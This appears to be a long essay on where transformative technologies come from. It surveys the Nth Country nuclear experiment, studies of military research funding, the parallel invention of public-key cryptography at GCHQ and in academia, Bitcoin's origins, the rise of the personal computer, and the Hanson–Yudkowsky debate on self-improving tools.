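The participants in the Nth Country Experiment worked from published sources, with unclassified help and some computing from the laboratory. Anything they wrote about weapon design immediately became secret, so by law they could not have discussed their own ideas with outsiders. They worked part-time for about three years, according to a State Department notice reproduced by the National Security Archive. The total effort was about three person-years, according to the Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). The participants learned afterwards that their device, if built, would have had about the same explosive force as the Hiroshima bomb.

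In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) summarises the official finding that essentially no secrets were left in weapon design. The experiment's physicists had an important advantage over the scientists of 1942 because they already knew for certain that a bomb would work. They could also read what governments had published since the war, including Smyth's report. Their success therefore shows how easy the design was to repeat, but it is weaker evidence of how hard it was to invent. No one built and tested the device, so the verdict rests on the judgement of the laboratory's own experts.

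The physicists did not have to obtain any fissile material, which the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory treated as a separate major problem for a country that wanted a small stockpile. Producing the material also takes a different kind of knowledge from designing a bomb. Wellerstein notes that the physics was the easiest part of the wartime work for the government to declassify, and the official accounts left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the plants without acknowledgment. Knowledge therefore still mattered in 1967, because a small group that could work out a design from library sources could not learn from them how to run Hanford.

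The Soviet bomb supports this. Soviet spies had obtained much information about the American design, including drawings, and Soviet scientists knew after August 1945 that such a weapon worked. Yet Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet project employed about 600,000 people, similar to his total for the Manhattan Project. Stolen plans saved the Soviet Union time and some mistakes, but it still had to build the factories. Every nuclear weapon since has come from a state.

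### Whether military research produces breakthroughs

People often cite the Manhattan Project as proof that governments can order a breakthrough. Economists have tested the broader claim that military research makes a country more inventive. The best wartime evidence concerns the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Vannevar Bush headed. OSRD began the American bomb project before the Army took over, and also funded work on radar, rockets, early computing and the mass production of penicillin.

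Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected all of the more than 2,200 contracts issued by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. When this spending peaked, the federal government had funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, over five times the share before the war. Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each pairing one county with one technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT. They compared clusters where the agency had funded a large share of the patents in the 1940s with clusters where it had funded none.

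Before the war, patenting followed parallel trends in the most heavily funded clusters and the unfunded ones. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than the unfunded ones. In Middlesex, an exceptional case, electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back briefly, and by 1960 were ten times their prewar level.

The effect lasted long after the agency closed. New firms started up in the funded clusters and others moved in, apparently because those areas already had people with the right skills. This is the benefit from nearby specialists that Hanson described, and it helped connected outsiders as well as institutions. Gross and Sampat found that the lasting effect did not come from the wartime contractors, from patents that built directly on wartime inventions or from further government money in the same places. The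 wartime money had gone mostly to elite universities and large firms. Senator Harley Kilgore complained during the war that independent inventors and small businesses had too little part in the work.

None of this shows that the agency produced many new ideas. Gross and Sampat counted patents, most of which protect ordinary improvements, and they describe the funding as mainly for applied research. The ideas behind the agency's best-known successes were older than the agency. Alexander Fleming had noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, Whittle had filed his jet patent in 1930, and several countries had working radar before the war. Wartime funding paid for engineers to make these things reliable and for factories to mass-produce them. There were exceptions. In early 1940, for example, two physicists at Birmingham used Admiralty money to build the cavity magnetron, a powerful source of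 short radio waves that greatly improved radar.

Military research continues in peacetime. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research in an industry or firm led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research there, even though the two might compete for the same scientists. For example, if a government spends $100 million on research in an industry and companies spend $300 million, an extra $10 million from the government would lead the companies to add $15 million to $18 million.

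A correlation between defence funding and private research would not show that one causes the other, because governments may give more money to industries that are about to grow anyway. In the published version of *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in predicted defence research, which depend more on military priorities than on an industry's commercial prospects. They studied industries across OECD countries and individual firms in France. The additional private research raised productivity, and part of the benefit went abroad, since companies in the same industry in other countries also spent more on research. This is good evidence that defence money encourages research. But a company that spends more on research may only be improving its existing products, so the finding doesn't show where transformative technologies come from.

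How the military chooses projects seems to matter, as well as how much it spends. In 2019 Pentagon officials worried that most of the information technology the department needed came from outside a "technologically isolated defense industrial base", as quoted in LSE's *Bottom up reforms to open up defense research contracting* (2021). The same researchers had found that the American defence sector had become less innovative than the rest of the economy since the early 1990s, a period in which many contractors merged, according to a summary published by the Cato Institute.

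The US Air Force normally told small companies exactly what it wanted, as in a call to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials" (Microeconomic Insights, *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*). In 2018 it also began to run open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might use. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of competition. Within each competition, a firm that just won an award and a firm that just missed one are probably similar in other ways, so a large difference in their later outcomes is likely to result from the award.

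Winners of open awards went on to get more defence contracts outside the programme, more venture capital and more patents. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but increased lock-in to the programme. The freedom to suggest the project seems to have helped in itself, since Howell and colleagues found that the open format didn't work only by attracting different kinds of firm.

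The Army's dealings with the Wright brothers suggest why. Its ordnance board could not write a sensible specification for an aeroplane in 1905 because nobody on it knew what an aeroplane could do, and the Army managed it in 1907 only with Wilbur's help. The state did set the goal of the Manhattan Project and direct everyone towards it, but by then Frisch, Peierls and the MAUD Committee had told it what to specify. The Air Force awards were small and mostly went to firms with modest products, so they aren't a fair test of a programme on that scale. They do suggest that a military which writes all its own requirements will miss ideas it has not already thought of.

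### What war takes away

War also moves researchers from one subject to another, and the losses are harder to see than the gains. Smyth describes a committee that American scientists set up in 1940 to stop journals from publishing sensitive work on uranium. The committee soon had almost no papers to check, largely because most of the country's physicists had moved to war work. The BBC, which had started a regular television service in 1936, shut it down in September 1939 and did not restart it until 1946.

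Wartime projects also competed with each other. Conant had wanted to shelve the bomb because he thought scientists could do more for the war in other fields. The British chose not to work on plutonium because they had too few people and preferred to concentrate on uranium-235.

The OSRD evidence cannot easily measure such losses. Gross and Sampat found that American invention shifted permanently towards electronics and communications after the war. In the technologies the agency had funded most heavily, patenting rose over 50 per cent more in the United States than in Britain and France. General war damage in Europe does not explain this gap, because the method first compares funded with unfunded technologies inside each country. But if American engineers had moved from textile machinery to electronics, patents would have fallen in the first field and risen in the second, widening the measured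 gap without any increase in invention overall. Gross and Sampat acknowledge a similar problem with their job figures, which may partly reflect work that moved between counties.

Diverting scientists to military work probably does the most harm to the earliest stage of research, because a government that wants results within two or three years has no reason to protect work with no known use. Hahn and Strassmann were trying to identify traces of unfamiliar substances in irradiated uranium. If Germany had put its chemists on urgent military work in 1938, it would have stopped projects like theirs.

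## Public-key cryptography and Bitcoin

The United States kept its bomb project secret, but its lead depended mostly on plants that its rivals had not built. In cryptography, the science of secret communication, a British agency was secretly several years ahead, but its lead consisted only of ideas and brought it almost no benefit. Between 1970 and 1974, three employees of GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects Britain's own, worked out public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments. Researchers at American universities, unaware of this work, reinvented it between 1974 and 1977 and published it.

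Two groups had the same ideas a few years apart, so this case is close to a natural experiment. But it mostly tests the effect of secrecy, because Stanford and MIT are established institutions too. The person most like an outsider was an undergraduate whose teacher had rejected his project.

### How to share a key

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. Until the 1970s, the recipient needed the same key to unscramble it. If the sender sent the key down the same line as the message, an eavesdropper would get both, so armies sent keys by courier.

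Giving each pair of people its own key becomes impractical as a network grows. Van Oorschot explains in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* that *n* people would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys. Ten people need 45 keys, a thousand need 499,500 and a million need about 500 billion. An army can manage with fewer because its chain of command determines in advance who will talk to whom, but a shop can't know who its next customer will be.

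In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they say. Their method uses remainders. Suppose Alice and Bob openly agree to use powers of 5 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. For example, 5² is 25, so they keep 2.

1. Alice secretly chooses 6. She works out 5⁶, which is 15,625, and sends Bob the remainder, 8.
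2. Bob secretly chooses 15. He works out 5¹⁵ and sends Alice the remainder, 19.
3. Alice raises Bob's 19 to the power of 6 and gets a remainder of 2.
4. Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power of 15 and also gets 2, which is now their shared key.

They get the same answer because both have calculated 5 to the power of 6 × 15, in a different order. The eavesdropper knows 23, 5, 8 and 19, but needs to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. With numbers this small, that takes six attempts (5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8). Real systems use a modulus hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a method for finding the answer on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Alice's own calculation stays easy because she can square repeatedly, reaching 5⁶⁴ with six squarings instead of 63 multiplications.

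### Ellis, Cocks and Williamson

James Ellis of GCHQ started with the military version of the problem. His former colleague Clifford Cocks said in a 2008 talk, *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, that demand for secure communications had grown rapidly in the 1960s and that managing the keys took a lot of work. Like everyone else, Ellis assumed that two sides had to share a secret before they could communicate secretly.

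Ellis changed his mind when he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone. Its unknown author suggested that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient knew exactly what had been added and could subtract it. The two sides needed no key because the recipient took part in the scrambling. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering in bed one night whether an ordinary cipher could work the same way, and proving within minutes that it could in principle. He reported this inside the agency in January 1970.

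James Ellis's proof relied on look-up tables far too large to build, and he didn't know enough number theory to replace them. Some colleagues thought the idea was crazy. Clifford Cocks had abandoned a doctorate in number theory at Oxford and had been at GCHQ for about six weeks when his mentor described the problem to him in 1973. He solved it at home that evening. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he said it had helped not to realise how many people had already failed.

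In his method, the recipient chooses two large prime numbers and sends out only their product. Suppose the primes are 3 and 5, so the product is 15. To send the number 7, the sender raises it to the power of 15, divides the result by 15 and sends the remainder, 13. The recipient uses the primes to work out from 13 that the message leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The only number below 15 that fits is 7.

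An interceptor would have to find the primes first. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, estimated that the work of finding them grows with the fourth root of their product, while the users' work grows with about the square or cube of the product's logarithm. For a 100-digit product, the interceptor would need about 10²⁵ steps and the users at most tens of millions.

Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, followed in January 1974 with a scheme that works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box, the recipient adds a second lock, the sender removes the first, and the recipient removes the second. Williamson later found the simpler exchange that Alice and Bob used above.

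### Merkle, Diffie and Hellman

In the autumn of 1974, Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, proposed a course project on how two people could agree on a key over a tapped line. Merkle recalls that the instructor rejected the proposal, so he dropped the course and continued the work alone.

In Merkle's solution, Alice sends Bob, say, a million puzzles, each of which takes some effort to solve and conceals a label and a key. Bob solves one at random and sends back its label, and Alice looks up the matching key. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle has that label and must solve about half a million on average to find it. Merkle submitted a paper describing the method in August 1975. Graham (1975), the editor handling it, rejected it on the advice of a cryptography expert, and the paper did not appear until April 1978.

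Two concerns led Diffie to public-key cryptography. In 1970 he was working at Stanford for the AI researcher John McCarthy, who expected people to buy and sell through home terminals, and Diffie wondered what would replace the signature on a contract. He also distrusted central authorities and disliked any system in which one office handed out everyone's keys. In May 1975 he thought of giving each person a pair of keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

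A mutual acquaintance had told Diffie about Merkle's problem. Diffie was at first convinced that it had no solution, but he "went back to thinking about the problem". In a 2005 talk, Merkle quoted Diffie as saying that Merkle had played a critical role. Hellman found the key exchange in May 1976. He told Communications of the ACM that it should bear Merkle's name as well, because the concept was Merkle's. Neither Hellman nor Diffie had a working public-key cipher, but Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found one at MIT in April 1977. Their method, RSA, is essentially the one Cocks had devised.

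| Step | At GCHQ | In the open | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy without a key agreed beforehand | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974; Diffie, May 1975 | nearly five years |
| A working cipher based on prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | about three and a half years |
| The Diffie–Hellman exchange | Williamson, written up in August 1976 | Hellman, May 1976 | none on paper |
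| Digital signatures | not proposed | Diffie, May 1975 | none |

(Ellis says that Williamson thought of the exchange long before he wrote it up.)

The open group depended heavily on institutions. The National Science Foundation, which funds American academic research, partly funded Diffie and Hellman's paper. It also supported RSA, together with the US Navy's research office. Merkle had his first idea without a grant or a laboratory, but he made little progress with editors and teachers before he wrote to Hellman in February 1976. Hellman took him on as a doctoral student.

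### Why the lead was worth so little

GCHQ considered using Cocks's method to save money on keys but decided that it was too expensive, because it would have needed special-purpose hardware and would still have been very slow. Cocks thinks the decision was correct at the time, and the slow adoption of public-key cryptography after it became public supports him. Van Oorschot finds little noticeable effect on society in the first decade after 1976. One of the first large-scale uses was in secure telephones that the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, began to deploy in the second half of the 1980s. Mass use began in March 1995, when the young company Netscape built the technology into its web browser so that people could send credit card numbers safely.

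So GCHQ could not have done much with the invention in 1973. But while hardware was getting cheaper, researchers working in the open were improving the method. In 1978 an MIT undergraduate, Loren Kohnfelder, proposed certificates, which prove who owns a public key. In 1985 Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently suggested using elliptic curves, which need shorter keys and less calculation. GCHQ shared Cocks's idea only with allied agencies, so none of these people could have built on it. Cocks himself learned of RSA from *Scientific American*.

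The two groups also had different users in mind, which probably explains why only one of them thought of signatures. A business partner may later deny having placed an order, and a court will want proof. A sender and receiver in the same army answer to the same commanders, who have less need of proof that would convince an outsider.

Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argued that GCHQ also failed to see the value of its discovery for managing keys. Diffie has pointed out that Ellis's 1970 report doesn't mention that use. Ellis and Cocks both said it was the whole motive, but only decades later. Cocks's 1973 note supports them, because its opening lines describe a method that needs no sharing of "key lists, machine set-ups, pluggings etc". GCHQ had evidently understood this use by then, but nobody has produced evidence that it considered signatures.

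Ellis wrote his history in 1987, and the agency kept it internal for ten years. It released the paper because Cocks was about to speak at a public conference, according to the agency's introduction, which Gutmann forwarded to a mailing list in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (1997). Ellis died shortly before the release. He had met Diffie, and *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) reports Ellis's view that the researchers working in the open had done more with the idea than GCHQ had.

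The NSA may have had a similar secret. CSL's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* reports that Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director in 1977, claimed that it had public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman. He gave no evidence. If he was right, the NSA's lead was even longer and had even less effect.

### The NSA's attempts at control

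The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but regarded their technique as classified anyway. In July 1977 an NSA employee, J. A. Meyer, wrote to the engineering society that had published them, warning that such articles might break the law on arms exports. He did not mention where he worked. Hellman and two students, one of them Merkle, were due to present new work at Cornell University that October. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) recounts that Stanford's lawyer thought they could legally go ahead, and told them the university would defend them in court but could not go to jail for them. Hellman gave the talks, with the students standing beside him, because a tenured professor could better survive a long prosecution.

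Inman visited California to find out why anyone outside government wanted cryptography. As far as he knew, the only other buyers were drug dealers. The researchers told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government wouldn't do it for them.

Inman then tried to get a law to restrict cryptographic research, modelled on the one for atomic secrets, but it had no chance in a Congress that wanted to free American trade from Pentagon controls. The constitutional protection of free speech would have been another obstacle. It was also too late by then, because *Scientific American* had described RSA in August 1977 and 7,000 people had written to MIT for the technical report. Inman settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent papers to the agency before publication. It lasted about ten years.

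The NSA had more success with funding and standards. It already reviewed NSF grant applications that touched on its work, and had approved the one Rivest used for RSA. According to a complaint in the NSA's internal history, the application's wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". In 1979 the NSA offered to fund Adleman in place of the NSF, but he protested, fearing that it would classify his results, and kept his NSF grant. When IBM designed a cipher that became the national standard in 1976, the NSA asked for 48-bit keys instead of 64-bit ones, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so the final standard had 1/256 as many possible keys as the original design.

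Export controls lasted longer than the attempt to stop publication. Until the mid-1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called PGP that let anyone encrypt email. When it spread abroad, prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it back in. Netscape had to sell foreigners a version with weaker 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French student broke one in eight days with borrowed computers. American firms complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors, courts began to treat program code as speech, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

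The controls failed because they were meant for goods that are hard to copy. A state can guard a uranium plant, but by 1978 the method for RSA was in libraries worldwide. The controls may still have delayed the spread of encryption. Inman later said that much less foreign traffic was encrypted than he had feared, though he attributed this to a lack of demand. The Pentagon has since come to side with the researchers, and the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* quotes a nomination that credits Diffie with creating "an entire new field of scientific inquiry".

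### Bitcoin

On 31 October 2008, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto sent a cryptography mailing list a nine-page design for electronic money that needed no bank. The software was running by January 2009. Nobody has established who Nakamoto was, and no institution has claimed to have backed the work. Bitcoin is the strongest modern case of an outsider building a complete working system alone.

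Digital money is hard to create because people can copy it. A bank keeps a ledger to stop customers from spending the same pound twice. Bitcoin instead gives every participant a copy of the ledger, so they need a way to agree on new entries. Voting doesn't work on an open network because a cheat can invent a million voters. Nakamoto made each participant's influence depend on how much calculation their computers do, which a cheat can't fake.

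Participants called miners compete to add the next block of payments. Each miner feeds the block and a trial number into a hash function, which turns any data into a short, effectively random string of bits. The miner keeps changing the number until the string starts with enough zeros. Ten zeros would take about a thousand attempts (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and each further zero doubles the work, but anyone can check the answer with one calculation. The winner adds the block and receives new bitcoins.

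Each block contains a digest of the one before, so to change an old payment, an attacker must redo the block that contains it and every later block while the honest miners keep adding more. An attacker who has a tenth of the computing power and is six blocks behind has a (0.1/0.9)⁶ chance of ever catching up, or about one in 530,000. An attacker with more than half of the power would eventually succeed.

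Nearly all the parts came from published research, as Arvind Narayanan and Jeremy Clark showed in ACM Queue in 2017.

| Part of Bitcoin | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Public keys in place of names | David Chaum, 1981 |
| A chain of records that nobody can alter unnoticed | Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, 1991 |
| Tree-shaped digests for checking single records quickly | Ralph Merkle, 1980 |
| Puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check | Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, 1992; Adam Back, 1997 |
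| Puzzle solutions as a source of money | Wei Dai's b-money, 1998; Nick Szabo's bit gold |

Every payment also carries a digital signature, the part of public-key cryptography that GCHQ had missed. Haber and Stornetta worked for the research laboratory of the American telephone companies, and Dwork and Naor for IBM. Back was a postdoctoral researcher and a cypherpunk, one of a loose group of activists who hoped to weaken governments and other central institutions through cryptography. (Hanson's essay on autarky had doubted a related hope, for digital credentials.)

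Narayanan and Clark see Nakamoto's originality in how Bitcoin's parts support each other. Miners protect the ledger because doing so earns them bitcoins, and bitcoins have value only because the ledger is secure. Earlier designers had treated a solved puzzle as money and had no good way to settle disagreements about who owned it. Academics mostly ignored Bitcoin for several years, and many argued informally that it couldn't work, even though it was already working.

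Nakamoto was therefore a connected outsider with unusually low costs, since a trial needed only an ordinary computer and some volunteers. Hal Finney, a programmer from the same futurist mailing list as Hanson and Yudkowsky, was one of the first volunteers. He received the first payment and reported bugs. Nakamoto's anonymity limits these conclusions, because Bitcoin would look much more like RSA if Nakamoto turned out to be a university research group.

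### What became of Bitcoin

Nakamoto stopped posting in late 2010 and left the software to volunteers. Most users soon went back to relying on companies. They bought and stored their bitcoins on exchanges. The largest exchange, Mt. Gox in Tokyo, collapsed in 2014 with about 650,000 bitcoins missing. Mining moved from home computers to warehouses of specialised chips.

Established finance became involved with Bitcoin later. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced Bitcoin futures in December 2017, and Coinbase, an American exchange founded in 2012, went public in 2021. In January 2024 US regulators approved funds that hold bitcoins and trade like shares, including one from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. By 2025 these funds held more than a million of the nearly 20 million bitcoins in existence. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the government to hold as a reserve the bitcoins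 it had seized.

People who consider Bitcoin transformative can point out that it created money with no issuer, which many economists had thought would never hold any value. All bitcoins together were worth over $2 trillion at times in 2025. Bitcoin also inspired thousands of other currencies, and their success made "smart contracts" practical. Szabo had proposed these programs, which move money automatically when set conditions are met, in 1994. People in countries with high inflation or strict currency controls have used Bitcoin to get their savings out.

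Few people use Bitcoin to pay for things, which is what Nakamoto designed it for. The basic network handles about seven payments a second, while card companies handle thousands. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021, but most of its citizens hardly used it, and in 2025 the government stopped requiring businesses to accept it. Narayanan and Clark were sceptical of the "blockchains" that banks were promoting, because many left out Nakamoto's contribution and used methods from the 1990s.

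Bitcoin does not seem to have been transformative so far, at least if a transformative technology has to change how a whole economy works. It has given investors a new asset and made it easier for criminals to collect ransoms, but most shops have never accepted it. Public-key cryptography easily meets that standard, because without it shops could not safely take card payments from strangers online.

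## The personal computer

Nakamoto could develop Bitcoin alone partly because an ordinary home computer was powerful enough by 2008. Popular histories trace the home computer to a garage in Los Altos, California, where Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak started Apple in 1976. Wozniak told Bloomberg in 2014 that the garage was "a bit of a myth". He said they designed nothing there and he did much of the work in his cubicle at the electronics company Hewlett-Packard. The parts and ideas he used came from many other places, and the US government had paid for some of them.

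### What institutions paid for

Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor developed the first integrated circuits, or microchips, in 1958 and 1959, mostly with their own money. Few companies wanted them at first. According to the economist John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), the US government bought practically the whole output in 1962, when a chip cost about $50. The big early orders were for the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft, in which low weight mattered more than price. By 1968 the average price was $2.33 and the military share had fallen to 37 per cent.

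The armed forces did not invent the chip, but they paid its manufacturers while those companies learned to make it cheaply. Private customers would probably have come eventually, since computer makers also wanted smaller circuits. In 1971 Intel, started by two of Fairchild's founders, put a whole processor on one chip for a Japanese calculator company.

The Pentagon also paid for research into how people might use computers. In the early 1960s a user typically handed in a stack of punched cards and came back hours later for the result. In 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took charge of computing research at ARPA, a Pentagon agency founded after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. He gave universities large grants for machines that would respond while the user waited, and let the researchers choose most of the details. His grants were more like the Air Force's open competitions of 2018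 than like ordinary military contracts.

ARPA also funded Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who wanted computers to help people solve hard problems. In his 1962 report, excerpted in Nielsen (2015), he explained that he meant a whole way of working, not "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations". On 9 December 1968 he demonstrated his system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He used a mouse, followed links between documents and edited text with a colleague some 30 miles away, who appeared on the screen by video. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction*, Charles Irby recalls arriving with no idea what to expect and being "completely blown away". Irby joined Engelbart's group and later helped to design the Xerox Star.

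Xerox opened PARC in 1970, just as computer scientists were looking for new funding because Congress had restricted the Pentagon to research with a direct military purpose. Robert Taylor, who had run ARPA's computing office, recruited many of them. Bill English, who had built the first mouse for Engelbart, came in 1971. Two years later PARC had the Alto, a computer for one person with a mouse and a screen that could show a page as it would look in print. Xerox made about 2,000 Altos at roughly $12,000 each, mostly for its own staff, and never put them on general sale.

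### What the hobbyists added

The first computer that large numbers of people bought for themselves was much cruder. In January 1975 the magazine *Popular Electronics* put the Altair 8800 on its cover. The Altair was a $397 kit from MITS, a small calculator company in Albuquerque that was close to bankruptcy. It had an Intel processor and enough memory for 256 characters, but no keyboard or screen, so the owner entered programs by flipping switches and read the results from a row of lights. MITS hoped to sell a few hundred but received thousands of orders within months.

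Established computer companies had not expected this demand. In 1974 the managers of Digital Equipment, the leading maker of minicomputers, which were about the size of a refrigerator and served a department or laboratory, turned down an employee's proposal for a small machine that schools and households could buy. They asked what anyone would do with a computer at home, and nobody had a very good answer at the time.

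Most of the Altair's buyers wanted a computer because they liked computers. About thirty enthusiasts met in a garage in Menlo Park on 5 March 1975 and founded the Homebrew Computer Club. The club soon moved to an auditorium at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a federally funded physics laboratory. Members exchanged chips, programs and circuit diagrams, much as the early aviators had exchanged designs. Wozniak gave away the plans for his first computer at the club, and Hewlett-Packard declined to make the machine.

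Apple sold only about 200 of the Apple I. To produce its successor, the Apple II, the company needed Mike Markkula, who had made money as a marketing manager at Intel and put in $250,000 in investment and loans. Two of the Apple II's main rivals in 1977 came from established companies, although neither had made computers before. Commodore sold calculators, and Tandy owned a chain of electronics shops. Tandy's computer outsold Apple's for the first few years.

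Hobbyists and students also wrote the software that made these machines useful. Bill Gates and Paul Allen, the founders of Microsoft, wrote a version of the BASIC programming language for the Altair in 1975, with help from another student, Monte Davidoff. They developed it on a Harvard computer that the Pentagon had paid for. A year later Gates complained in an open letter that fewer than a tenth of Altair owners had bought the program, because most had copied it.

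Dan Bricklin thought of an electronic spreadsheet while he was a student at Harvard Business School. His friend Bob Frankston wrote the program, VisiCalc, mostly at night, when time on an MIT computer was cheaper. That computer ran Multics, which ARPA had helped finance. VisiCalc went on sale for the Apple II in 1979. It let a shopkeeper change one price and see the effect on a year's profits, and many people bought an Apple II just to run it.

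These connected outsiders depended on institutions at almost every step, but no institution had asked them for a spreadsheet or a home computer. They found customers and uses that Digital Equipment's managers could not think of.

### The Star and the Macintosh

Xerox finally tried to sell PARC's ideas in April 1981, when it launched the Star. By then the hobbyists' machines had grown into an industry selling computers that ordinary people could afford.

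| Computer | Launch | Basic price | Mouse and windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altair 8800 (MITS) | January 1975 | $397 (kit) | no |
| Apple II | 1977 | $1,298 | no |
| Star (Xerox) | April 1981 | $16,595 | yes |
| IBM Personal Computer | August 1981 | $1,565 | no |
| Lisa (Apple) | January 1983 | $9,995 | yes |
| Macintosh (Apple) | January 1984 | $2,495 | yes |

The Star was part of an office system, and a customer who wanted several workstations, shared storage and a laser printer could easily pay $50,000 to $100,000. Xerox sold it mainly through salespeople who knew copiers. Other companies couldn't write programs for it, so no outsider could give customers a new reason to buy it, as Bricklin and Frankston had done for the Apple II with VisiCalc.

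Jobs and some Apple engineers had seen PARC's work in December 1979. In return, Apple let Xerox buy 100,000 of its shares for $1 million before Apple went public. Apple adapted what it saw to make it cheaper. Dean Hovey, who helped design its mouse, recalled that Xerox's version cost about $300 and that Jobs wanted one that cost $15 to make. The Lisa, Apple's first computer based on these ideas, was still too expensive and sold badly. The Macintosh cost about 15 per cent as much as Xerox's Star, partly because it came out nearly three years later, when chips were cheaper.

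The laser printer, invented at PARC, earned Xerox a fortune, but Microsoft profited more from the graphical interface than either Xerox or Apple. In the 1990s Microsoft's Windows brought the interface to far more people, on cheap computers from dozens of manufacturers. TidBITS's *Douglas Engelbart* (1998) observes that people tend to credit the interface to Apple, or sometimes to PARC, and that fewer realise how much of it goes back to Engelbart.

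### IBM buys its parts

The manufacturers of those cheap computers got their chance from IBM. The company dominated the market for mainframes, the large computers used by banks and government departments, but Bower and Christensen (1995) note in *Disruptive Technologies* that it missed the start of the minicomputer market by years. In 1980 an IBM manager, William Lowe, told his superiors that the company could not build a personal computer by its normal methods. They let him start a small unit in Boca Raton, Florida, far from headquarters, where it could ignore most of IBM's procedures.

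The unit finished the IBM Personal Computer in about a year because it bought nearly everything from outside. The machine used an Intel processor, other companies' disk drives and an operating system from Microsoft, which had bought the original version from a small company in Seattle. IBM's name reassured businesses that had considered earlier personal computers toys, and programmers wrote software for the machine because they expected businesses to buy it.

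IBM later lost control of the market because of the same decision. Anyone could buy the processor from Intel, and Microsoft had kept the right to sell its operating system to others. In 1982 Compaq, a new company in Texas, announced a computer that ran IBM's programs, and many others followed. IBM left the business in 2005. Its protected unit had brought a slow company into a new market quickly, but the suppliers kept a larger share of the profits.

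### Tools that make tools

Engelbart's laboratory used its own tools to build better ones, so it might have improved faster and faster until nobody could catch up. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints blog posts from 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed over why this did not happen.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that picks a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He thought Engelbart had come closer to this plan than anyone else he knew of, though Engelbart had never talked of taking over the world. Engelbart saw very early what computers could do and led a skilled team for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools.

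Hanson doubted that a trip through time to see modern software would have made much difference. He argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. The history of the personal computer supports him. Engelbart's group had the mouse, but other people worked out how to make it for $15 and what a shopkeeper might want from a screen. In another post, Hanson listed conditions that keep a leader from getting far ahead, including leaks of information, shared standards and the need to buy from others. Engelbart's staff took his ideas to PARC, which showed its own work to Apple.

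Still, this is one case, and a group that is losing its money and staff is not a fair test of how far better tools can take anyone. An anonymous reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that the plan had worked, because today's chip designers could not do without today's chips. That is true of the industry, but it doesn't show that a small group could do the same, because by then millions of people were making the improvements.

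Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed but gave a different reason. He thought Engelbart had overestimated how much of a person's thinking a computer could assist. If fighting with a typewriter takes only a tenth as much of a writer's mental effort as Engelbart believed, a word processor that he expected to raise the writer's productivity by 20 per cent would raise it by only 2 per cent, because it can't help the writer think of a good argument. Yudkowsky also thought that Engelbart had imagined users as intelligent as himself.

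Yudkowsky compared the process to the chain reaction in uranium, which grows only if each fission causes more than one other. With tools, growth depends on how much further improvement each improvement leads to. In one of his examples, a 50 per cent gain in productivity leads to a further gain of 10 per cent, and then to one of 1 per cent. A team of 50 would end up doing the work of about 83 people (50 × 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01). If the outside world had a thousand times as many people working on the problem, the team would still be far behind.

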